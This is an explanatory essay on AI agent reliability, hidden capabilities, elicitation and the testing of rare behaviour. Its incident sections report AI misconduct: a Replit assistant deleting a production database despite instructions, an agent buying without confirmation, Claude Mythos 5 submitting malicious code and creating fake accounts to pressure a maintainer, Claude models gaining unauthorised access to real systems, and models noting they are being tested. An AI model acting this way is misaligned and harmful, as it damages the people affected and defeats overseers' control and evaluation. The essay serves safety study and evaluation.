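Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that the trouble lies deeper, in the autoregressive, token-by-token design of language models. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, whatever came before, and the model can never get back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

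(1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance that each token makes the answer wrong, is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and an answer of 1,000 tokens has almost none. LeCun still called auto-regressive models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Nobody disputes the algebra, but it is an open question whether the errors of real systems are independent and impossible to recover from (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*). LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that independence was a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). The post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that a model can write down a wrong answer while it reasons and then correct it, which the formula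 rules out.

Allowing for recovery changes the result completely. Suppose a model that has gone off course gets back with probability r at each step. The chance that it is on course after n steps is

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

The second part shrinks as n grows, so the chance of being on course levels off instead of falling to zero. The table uses e = 0.01.

| Steps | No recovery | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
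|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 91% |

This is also a simplification, but it better describes an agent that tests its code and rereads its files. Agents could hardly have produced the Navier–Stokes proofs if they could never recover from an early mistake.

Pretraining on real text gives a model little practice at repairing its own mistakes, but reinforcement learning can reward an attempt that includes a mistake and still ends correctly. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger against base models than against today's reasoning models and agents.

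The formula does apply to irreversible mistakes. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with a one in 1,000 chance of destroying something irreplaceable, it has a 37% chance of finishing without doing so.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of serious failures of this kind. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent bought something without the user's confirmation. The paper argues that an average success rate hides what people most need to know about such systems.

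Two ways of scoring repeated attempts show what the average leaves out. The score pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Two imaginary agents both average 80% on a set of 100 tasks. The steady one always succeeds on the same 80 tasks and always fails on the other 20. The erratic one has an 80% chance of success on every task.

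| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The last row is one of Rabanser and colleagues' measures, the average of (2p − 1)² over all the tasks. It is 1 if each task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. The erratic agent is more useful to someone who can recognise a right answer among five attempts, but the steady agent is safer when every attempt counts, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

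Rabanser and colleagues used 12 measures in all, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out another 24 τ-bench tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

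The researchers ran each task five times with the same instructions. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data or made tools fail at random. After each agent finished, they asked it how confident it was that it had succeeded.

| Dimension | What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, took similar steps and used similar resources | Outcomes varied in all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so |
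| Robustness | How far accuracy fell after tool failures, format changes and rewording | Most models coped with failures and new formats, but rewording still hurt many of them |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's confidence matched its success | Newer models judged their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they had failed |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how serious the violations were | Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

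Accuracy rose steadily over those two years. The overall reliability score, which averages the first three dimensions, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

The predictability result shows why calibration isn't enough. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence after every one is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help identify which tasks it failed. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was about as useful as a random number for deciding which results to accept.

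Some of the variation between runs comes from rounding in the computation, which can depend on things such as how busy the servers are. Results varied even where the researchers could set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing tokens, to zero. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs, and everything the agent does afterwards may then be different.

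The finding that reliability lags behind capability has some caveats. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so the overall score had less room to rise. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent set-up for each, and much stronger models have come out since.

High accuracy also guarantees some consistency. If an agent's average success rate a is at least 50%, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.81 at 95%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be consistent, but note that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder tasks. They add that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable working alone.

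### Would understanding make models reliable?

Better understanding would prevent some of these failures. Anyone who understands "cancel my subscription" also understands "end my plan", so a model that does much worse when a request is rephrased this way is probably relying on the wording.

But a system can have a good internal model and still behave erratically, as the taxi network did when it lost track of its position on an accurate map. Whether understanding would make models reliable therefore depends partly on what "understanding" means. Understanding doesn't guarantee reliability if it means having and using such a model, but if it means being able to succeed across the cases a concept covers, erratic results are evidence against it.

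A model may also know that an act is wrong and still do it. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

Its researchers later replayed the scenario, as they describe in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when they asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Its answers were therefore a poor guide to its conduct, much as a model that defines a concept correctly may still fail to apply it.

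One possible explanation is that post-training rewarded good answers to ethical questions in some tasks and reaching a goal in others, without connecting the two. The replay doesn't establish this, and people also do things they say are wrong. But the replay does show that a developer who wants to know whether an agent will attack someone has to test what it does as well as what it says.

The test was unusual because the model had internet access and its cybersecurity safeguards were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), so we can't infer much about ordinary use from the attack rate. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested, so we can't be sure they would behave as well elsewhere.

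### Checking the work from outside

A result can be reliable even if the model that produced it is not, as long as something else checks it. In October 2026, Anthropic described a large example in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Such work used to take experts years. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

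A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Its verdict doesn't depend on whether Claude understood the library, guessed or needed hundreds of attempts. If each attempt has only a 5% chance of producing a valid proof, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one, and the checker will identify it. With an exact checker, the important figure is therefore pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and inconsistency mainly adds time and expense.

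An imperfect checker gives much weaker protection. If it accepts every good answer but also a share f of bad ones, the share of accepted answers that are good is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With the same 5% chance of success per attempt, 98% of accepted answers are good if the checker lets through one bad answer in 1,000, but only 51% are good if it lets through one in 20. A model that keeps trying until the more lenient checker accepts an answer will often end up with a bad one.

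Using a model to check its own answers calls for caution because the same error can affect both the answer and the check. In the SimpleQA experiment, the models still answered 9% to 20% of questions incorrectly after comparing their two attempts.

Even an exact checker covers only the property someone wrote down. For example, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V, a family of processors, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the library does what its users want. Somebody has to choose the right properties to prove, which requires understanding what the software is for. Nobody has a complete formal statement of what makes a research plan or a legal letter good, so people still have to read them.

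## Why abilities can stay hidden

A hidden capability is something a model can do that its ordinary use or testing hasn't shown. Developers choose the data and the rewards, but they learn what a model can do mostly by trying it out, and a failed attempt doesn't show that the ability is missing. For example, a proof checker can confirm that a model can prove something only if somebody gives the model that task. Elicitation means getting a model to show a hidden capability through better prompts, repeated attempts, tools or further training.

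### Predicting experts and beginners

A base model learns from text by professors, schoolchildren and people who are guessing. To predict posts on a homework forum accurately, it has to predict wrong answers as well as right ones. The quality of its output therefore depends on the kind of author the context suggests, and may be far below the best it can produce.

Suppose that experts answer a certain kind of chemistry question correctly 95% of the time and beginners 20% of the time, and that a model has learned to predict both. Its chance of a right answer is then

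P(right) = P(expert) × 0.95 + P(beginner) × 0.20

The model is right 27.5% of the time when the context makes an expert author 10% likely, and 87.5% of the time when the context makes one 90% likely, with no change to its weights. Someone who tested it only in the first context would badly underestimate its ability.

The best-known statement of this idea is *Simulators*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer janus. It compares a predictive model to the laws of physics, which apply equally to clever people, foolish people and rocks. The model is the simulator, and the characters in its text are "simulacra". According to the post, a good predictor can simulate characters with any goals and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. Alexander's *Janus' Simulators* retells the post's story of a user who got a poor answer from GPT, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer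 the same question and got a much better one.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe chatbots in similar terms. They imagine a chatbot playing twenty questions. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the model may just give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. They think the same is true of the character a model plays, since the text so far narrows the possible characters but doesn't fix one. In their view, the model simulating these characters can do at least everything they can do between them, so testing one character measures only part of what the model can do.

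Asking a model to answer as a genius can't give it skill it lacks. If it can't work out a cure for a disease, it will most likely write something that only sounds like a genius describing one. Both accounts concern base models. Post-training makes a capable assistant the default character, so telling a current model to answer as an expert probably helps much less than it did in 2022. But post-training also teaches models to refuse some requests, which can hide an ability without removing it. Models can also deliberately underperform on tests.

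### Skills that training doesn't list

The training loss rewards anything that improves prediction, including abilities nobody wanted. For example, a model that can tell who wrote the first half of a comment can better predict the second half. In a comment collected in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus describes giving the base version of GPT-4 the text of comments by two members of an online forum. The model gave about a 92% probability to the right name for one writer and 6% for the other. A reply pointed out that the first writer was easy to identify because they had posted more than 11,000 comments on the forum. Still, nobody had trained GPT-4 to identify authors, and it would seldom show this skill in ordinary use, because people rarely end a comment by guessing who wrote it.

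Millière and Buckner conclude that we can't reliably predict all of a model's abilities before training it, though people can often trace an ability back to the data afterwards. For example, it isn't very surprising that a model that has read thousands of chess games can produce plausible moves. Such explanations make the abilities less impressive, but they are little help to someone who has to decide in advance what to test, since nobody has read the trillions of tokens in the training data.

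Step-by-step reasoning is the classic case of an ability that testers had missed. In 2022 Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems. An early OpenAI model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder set. The researchers hadn't changed the model's weights. The added sentence made the model write out its working, which gave it more computation before it answered. It also made the text resemble worked solutions, which tend to end in correct answers.

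Developers now train models to reason like this by default, so the trick is out of date, but the format of a test can still make a large difference to the score. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports that a model, before its final round of reinforcement learning, solved 26% of a set of difficult mathematics problems on the first try when given a template that skipped the reasoning stage. With the template meant for reasoning and twice the token limit, it solved 61%. The final round of reinforcement learning raised this to 69%, a much smaller gain than the one from changing the template and token limit.

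### Present inside before prompts can reach it

Sometimes a network has already learned to produce something, but no ordinary prompt gets it to do so. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) showed this with small diffusion models. The researchers trained the models on tiny pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. The prompts were lists of numbers for colour and size, not sentences.

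Early in training, the models produced something close to one of the classes they had seen. By about 8,000 training steps, some of the five runs produced small blue circles nearly every time, while others still failed. The researchers then tried two other methods on copies saved earlier in training. They either added the component for "blue" directly to the model's internal activations or asked for an exaggerated blue, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps.

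Neither method worked before about 6,000 steps, so pushing the model towards "blue" wasn't enough on its own to produce the picture. Park and colleagues also took the part of a fully trained model that processes the prompt and put it into copies saved earlier in training. Copies from about the same point onward responded correctly to ordinary prompts. So the models seem to have first learned to vary colour and size separately, and only later to connect the prompt to that ability.

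Ordinary prompts may never bring out an ability that can be brought out by changing a model's activations. In an experiment with photographs of faces, the model had to combine two features it hadn't seen together, "female" and "with hat". Changing the activations began to work at around 500,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts still failed after two million.

Incomplete captions made the problem worse. When the researchers removed the word "red" from every caption of a red triangle, the model treated redness as part of being a triangle and drew a red one when asked for blue. When they removed the word from half of the captions, ordinary prompts for a blue triangle still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, but exaggerated prompts worked in all five after about 1,000. People also leave obvious details out of captions. Hardly anyone describes a strawberry as red, and Park and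 colleagues show an image generator that drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one.

Park and colleagues suggest that hidden abilities of this kind are common in generative models. Their experiments don't show this for large models, because most of the pictures were simple shapes and the researchers knew exactly which ability to look for. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a large model or of the directions in which to push them.

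### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and similar sums until they reached 13 billion weights, and then did much better. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, developers could not foresee them by testing smaller models.

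Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, rather than as simply right or wrong, the improvement became gradual.

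A ten-token answer might be marked correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If an answer has ten tokens, all of which must be right, and errors are independent, raising a model's accuracy per token from 50% to 80% raises its share of correct answers from about 0.1% to only 11%. The next 15 points raise that share to 60%. Small tests make the improvement look even more sudden, because they can miss rare successes. At 50% per token, the model would get about one answer in a thousand right, but a test with 200 questions has an 82% chance of recording none.

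This explains many of the sharp curves, but it doesn't make abilities easy to predict. People usually need the whole answer, so a model's usefulness can still jump. To see the gradual improvement in advance, researchers must already have thought of the task and found a way to give partial credit. The average loss falls smoothly whether or not a model is about to become good at identifying authors. Some changes inside a network are also abrupt. Park and colleagues found a sudden change even when they bypassed ordinary prompts, but they tracked one model during training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes.

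### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

If post-training only brings out what a base model can already do, then base models have many hidden abilities, and a tester could in principle find them before post-training begins. But if post-training creates new abilities, testing the base model isn't enough.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

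An invented pair of problems shows how this can happen. The middle columns give the chance of success on each attempt.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more useful on A, but it has lost its rare successes on B.

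Lucky guesses could inflate the original models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest school problems that the models solved. The original model solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues also found that the original model gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's reasoning widened the range of problems it could solve.

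Several studies from 2026 support this side. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 publicly released models with the reasoning models they started from. Most of the gains came from finishing within the token limit or being right more often on problems the starting model could sometimes solve. Problems the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, and just 3.5% of those results held up after more attempts or a closer reading.

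Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the individual tokens that matter. Reinforcement learning had raised a small model's success on competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed, which was about 4% of the time. This raised success to 18.4%. Only forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised it to 13.2%. So the original model already had most of the ability, in the sense that it could write nearly all of a good solution. But greater confidence in its own choices would not fully explain the gain from the other 4%. When the researchers kept "Alright" and used the original model's own preferred token at the points of disagreement, success reached only 14.7%.

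The opposing evidence comes mostly from tasks where researchers control what the model has already seen. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model separate operations on strings of letters. After reinforcement learning, the model could combine these operations in new ways, including in longer chains than it had practised. Next-token training on the same data did not produce this ability.

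In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network to shorten strings one rule at a time. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". They then rewarded the network only for reaching the right final letter within 256 tokens. Before this second stage, it solved none of the 32 test problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". Because each step in this task is either valid or invalid, the researchers could confirm that these shortcuts followed the rules and weren't just tricks that earned the reward.

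The network went from zero to reliable success on these levels, even though reinforcement learning can't reward a success that never occurs. It could do this because most of its training problems were easy enough to solve without shortcuts, and the shortcuts it picked up along the way brought harder problems within reach. However, these levels were designed to be hard, with a limit of 256 tokens that was too short for the long route. With more tokens, the original network might have solved some of them slowly.

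The two sides may be describing different conditions. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved the success rate on the first attempt but not over 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could only occasionally solve, also raised success over 128 attempts, even on problems with up to 20 steps. The models needed some earlier exposure to a new setting before reinforcement learning could carry a skill over to it. Training succeeded when that setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, but failed when it made up 0.1% or less.

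Researchers still disagree about how much a model must already have seen. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain sub-problems only if the model had first seen some two-part chains, which conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) found that reinforcement learning had brought only modest gains on real mathematics problems chosen because the original models failed them.

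Reinforcement learning can discover new things in other domains. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, rediscovered the standard corner patterns that people had developed over many centuries, then replaced some of them with better ones. Go is well suited to this kind of learning because every game ends in a clear result and the program can play millions of them.

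Part of the dispute is about what it means for an ability to be "in" the base model. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so any proof is in the model in a trivial sense, as Yue and colleagues recognise. In practice, it matters how many attempts the model needs to produce it. Most tests would miss an ability that shows up once in 100 attempts, but a developer could easily strengthen it. An ability that would take a billion attempts is effectively absent until training builds it. The language models in these studies have at most 32 billion weights and usually had far less reinforcement learning than the strongest models of 2026, so we can't infer from these results how much of the Navier–Stokes proof was within reach of a base model.

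### Where each view expects hidden abilities

If models only interpolate between familiar cases, their hidden abilities should be close to what the training data covers. A model that fails a question might pass a version worded more like the text it learned from, but testers would find few hidden abilities on tasks very different from that text. If the strong view of Sutskever and Hinton is right, a model could have any ability that follows from the rules it has learned, including combinations that nobody has written down. Testers would then have far more hidden abilities to find, and the number would grow as models got better at prediction.

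If models contain a mixture of mechanisms, they should often have hidden abilities closely related to the tasks they visibly fail. One example is the model that wrongly gives Tuesday for 11 September 2031. On the interpolation view, it has probably learned the weekdays of much-discussed dates and little else. On the strong view, it should be able to handle even leap years and unfamiliar calendars once someone explains their rules. On the mixed view, it may have a sound calendar rule that works for 10 and 12 September, but an association between 11 September and Tuesday overrides that rule on the 11th.

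The image generators fit the mixed view best, since they could already produce small blue circles when the ordinary request failed. So do the large gains from changing a template or forcing a first word. The experiments on strings and arithmetic also show that a little training on problems a model occasionally solves can create some abilities just beyond what it can already do. A model's failure on one task is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability if it succeeds on closely related tasks, and stronger evidence if it fails on those too.

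## How unknown capabilities and risks are looked for

Most tests for dangerous abilities target an ability that someone has already thought of. Someone who worries that a model could break into computer networks, for example, writes tasks that require it and counts how many the model completes. Nobody could have tested GPT-4 this way for identifying who wrote a forum comment, because nobody had thought of that ability until a user stumbled on it. Researchers searching for unknown abilities have no list to work through, and if they find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong places.

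Many surprises have turned up by accident. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, mostly from researchers who were working on something else. They chose cases of that kind, so the collection doesn't show how often a deliberate search would succeed.

The July 2026 incident with Claude Mythos 5 fits the same pattern. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether the model could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. A score for retrieving the data would not have recorded those actions, so somebody had to look at what the model did during the runs to find them.

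### More attempts, tools and further training

Testers looking for a specific ability can try harder to bring it out, most simply by repeating the test. AISI's test The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and a later version in six. The later version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done, in three of ten attempts.

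If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, a tester who tries once will miss the ability 70% of the time, and one who tries ten times will miss it about 3% of the time. But ten attempts are too few for comparing models. If the two versions of Mythos were equally capable, their results would still differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time by chance.

Test results also depend on which tools the model can use. For example, a tester who tried shift ciphers without giving the model the code interpreter would underestimate what people can do with it in practice.

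Testers can also fine-tune a copy of the model on examples of the task. Success is then harder to interpret, because the training may have created the ability instead of revealing it. This often makes little difference when judging risk, because if a short training run can produce a dangerous ability, anyone who can train the model could get the same result.

All of these methods have blind spots. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a search for the prompt most likely to produce some behaviour may find one so strange that no user would ever write it. The search may also miss the behaviour, because it covered the wrong kinds of prompts or stopped at one only slightly better than similar prompts. And however hard testers try, they are looking only for abilities that somebody thought of beforehand.

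### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers run n independent trials and never see the behaviour that worries them. If the behaviour has a probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, we can rule out any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value we can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

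p ≈ 3/n

| Clean trials | Highest rate they leave open | Events that rate would produce in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Ten thousand trials would be a large test by current standards, but even if the event never occurs in them, it could still occur 300,000 times in a billion uses. It might also never occur, but a test of this size can't establish that.

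Even this bound holds only if the trials resemble real use. Not seeing the behaviour in English trials is weak evidence about requests in Swahili, and trials in an obviously artificial setting provide little evidence about real use if the model behaves differently when it seems to be under test. The graders also have to notice the behaviour. If they catch only half the cases, the bound doubles to 6/n.

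### Forecasting rare behaviour

Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a prompt would produce an unwanted output, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. This gives more information per trial than an ordinary test, which records only whether the output appeared. For a specific output, they could compute the probability from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the output to appear. A prompt with a one in a million chance of producing something harmful is more worrying than one with a one in a trillion chance, but both would look safe in an ordinary test.

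The method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of prompts, for example 1,000, from the kind that users are expected to send.
2. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare a score that high is.
4. Extend the line to estimate the worst prompt in a much larger number.

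The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to plan for floods larger than any on record. In terms of probabilities, it says that

−ln p(n) ≈ A × n⁻ᵈ

Here about one prompt in n has an elicitation probability of at least p(n), and the researchers fit the numbers A and d to the sample. In an invented example with A = 31.1 and d = 0.176, each tenfold increase in n divides −ln p(n) by 1.5.

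| One prompt in | −ln p | Chance that such a prompt produces the output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 sampled prompts once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the forecast is that among a million users' prompts, one will probably produce the output about once in every 15 tries.

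The researchers tested their forecasts on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all settings, the method underestimated in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the average prompt. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

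The forecasts can also cover risks that no single prompt reveals. If users send n prompts once each, the chance of at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 50,000 chance of producing it, the total is 86%.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues varied the standing instructions that tell a model what kind of assistant to be. They forecast how likely the model would be to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under the worst of these instructions. The forecasts were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The questions were invented and multiple-choice, and a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does as an agent.

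The largest extrapolation in these experiments was to a thousand times as many uses as the sample. Extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to a billion uses would be a millionfold increase, and the estimate would depend on a line fitted to ten points. The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble the sample, but people who want harmful output change their requests when the first ones fail. Finally, researchers have to describe the unwanted output before they can measure its probability.

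### Models that invent tests for other models

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, tried to remove the need for a name. They had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject", in a loop:

1. A program keeps an archive of the tasks found so far, beginning with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
2. The scientist sees a random selection from the archive and writes a new family of tasks as computer code, including the instructions and a way to score the answers.
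3. The scientist compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The program records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. They fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming, creative writing and legal interpretation. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues that the researchers couldn't find online. But when told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it didn't replace "dog".

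The researchers asked people to check the results, and they judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. To compare the automatic scoring with human judgement, the researchers used the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of answers the program marked correct that people also marked correct, and R is the share of answers people marked correct that the program also marked correct. The result was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The program marked slightly too many answers correct, and agreement fell on the tasks that people rated very difficult. This is a problem because a surprising ability would be most important on those tasks.

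One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. The task describes a solid object from the front, the side and above. Read literally, the front view is seven units tall and the side view is five, so no object fits both. Yet the paper presents GPT-4o's answer, a square pyramid, as a surprising success at spatial reasoning.

The list of abilities also depends heavily on which model proposes the tasks. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, with GPT-4o still the subject, it found 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups, including many unusual ones, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echoes. GPT-4o's abilities hadn't changed, so the shorter list from its own search must have left out a great deal. Even after 5,000 rounds, about a fifth of GPT-4o's own proposals were still new. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists. This should help, although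 models trained on similar text may all miss the same abilities.

These experiments used models from 2024 and tasks that take a single reply. Such tasks can't reveal an ability that appears only when an agent works for hours with tools. Newer models should be better at inventing and scoring tasks, as the researchers expected, but there are also many more abilities to find in them.

### Auditing agents

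An auditing agent looks for bad conduct over a whole conversation or task. Anthropic released two open-source programs for this in 2025, Petri and Bloom. In Petri, one model plays the user and simulates the tools available to the model under test, and another model then scores the transcript. Bloom generates situations in which a behaviour that a researcher has described might occur, and measures how often it does. Petri can explore more freely than Bloom, although people still write its opening instructions and scoring criteria.

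Agents can also search records of a model's past behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such search, which failed at first and then did better. In some cybersecurity tests, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic had an agent search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

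That search overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced models. The overlooked transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which the agent had never examined.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

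The search found all four known incidents again, which is a sensible check but a small sample. By the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, this result is compatible with a search that catches only 47% of such incidents, which would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The first scan would also miss any harmful conduct that left no trace of internet access. So the search is good evidence about incidents like the four Anthropic knew of, but weaker evidence about other kinds.

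### Comparing a model before and after training

Looking inside a model might reveal capabilities or risks that no test brings out. But for most probes, researchers have to specify in advance what to look for. One way to avoid this is to compare a model's activations before and after some training to see what changed.

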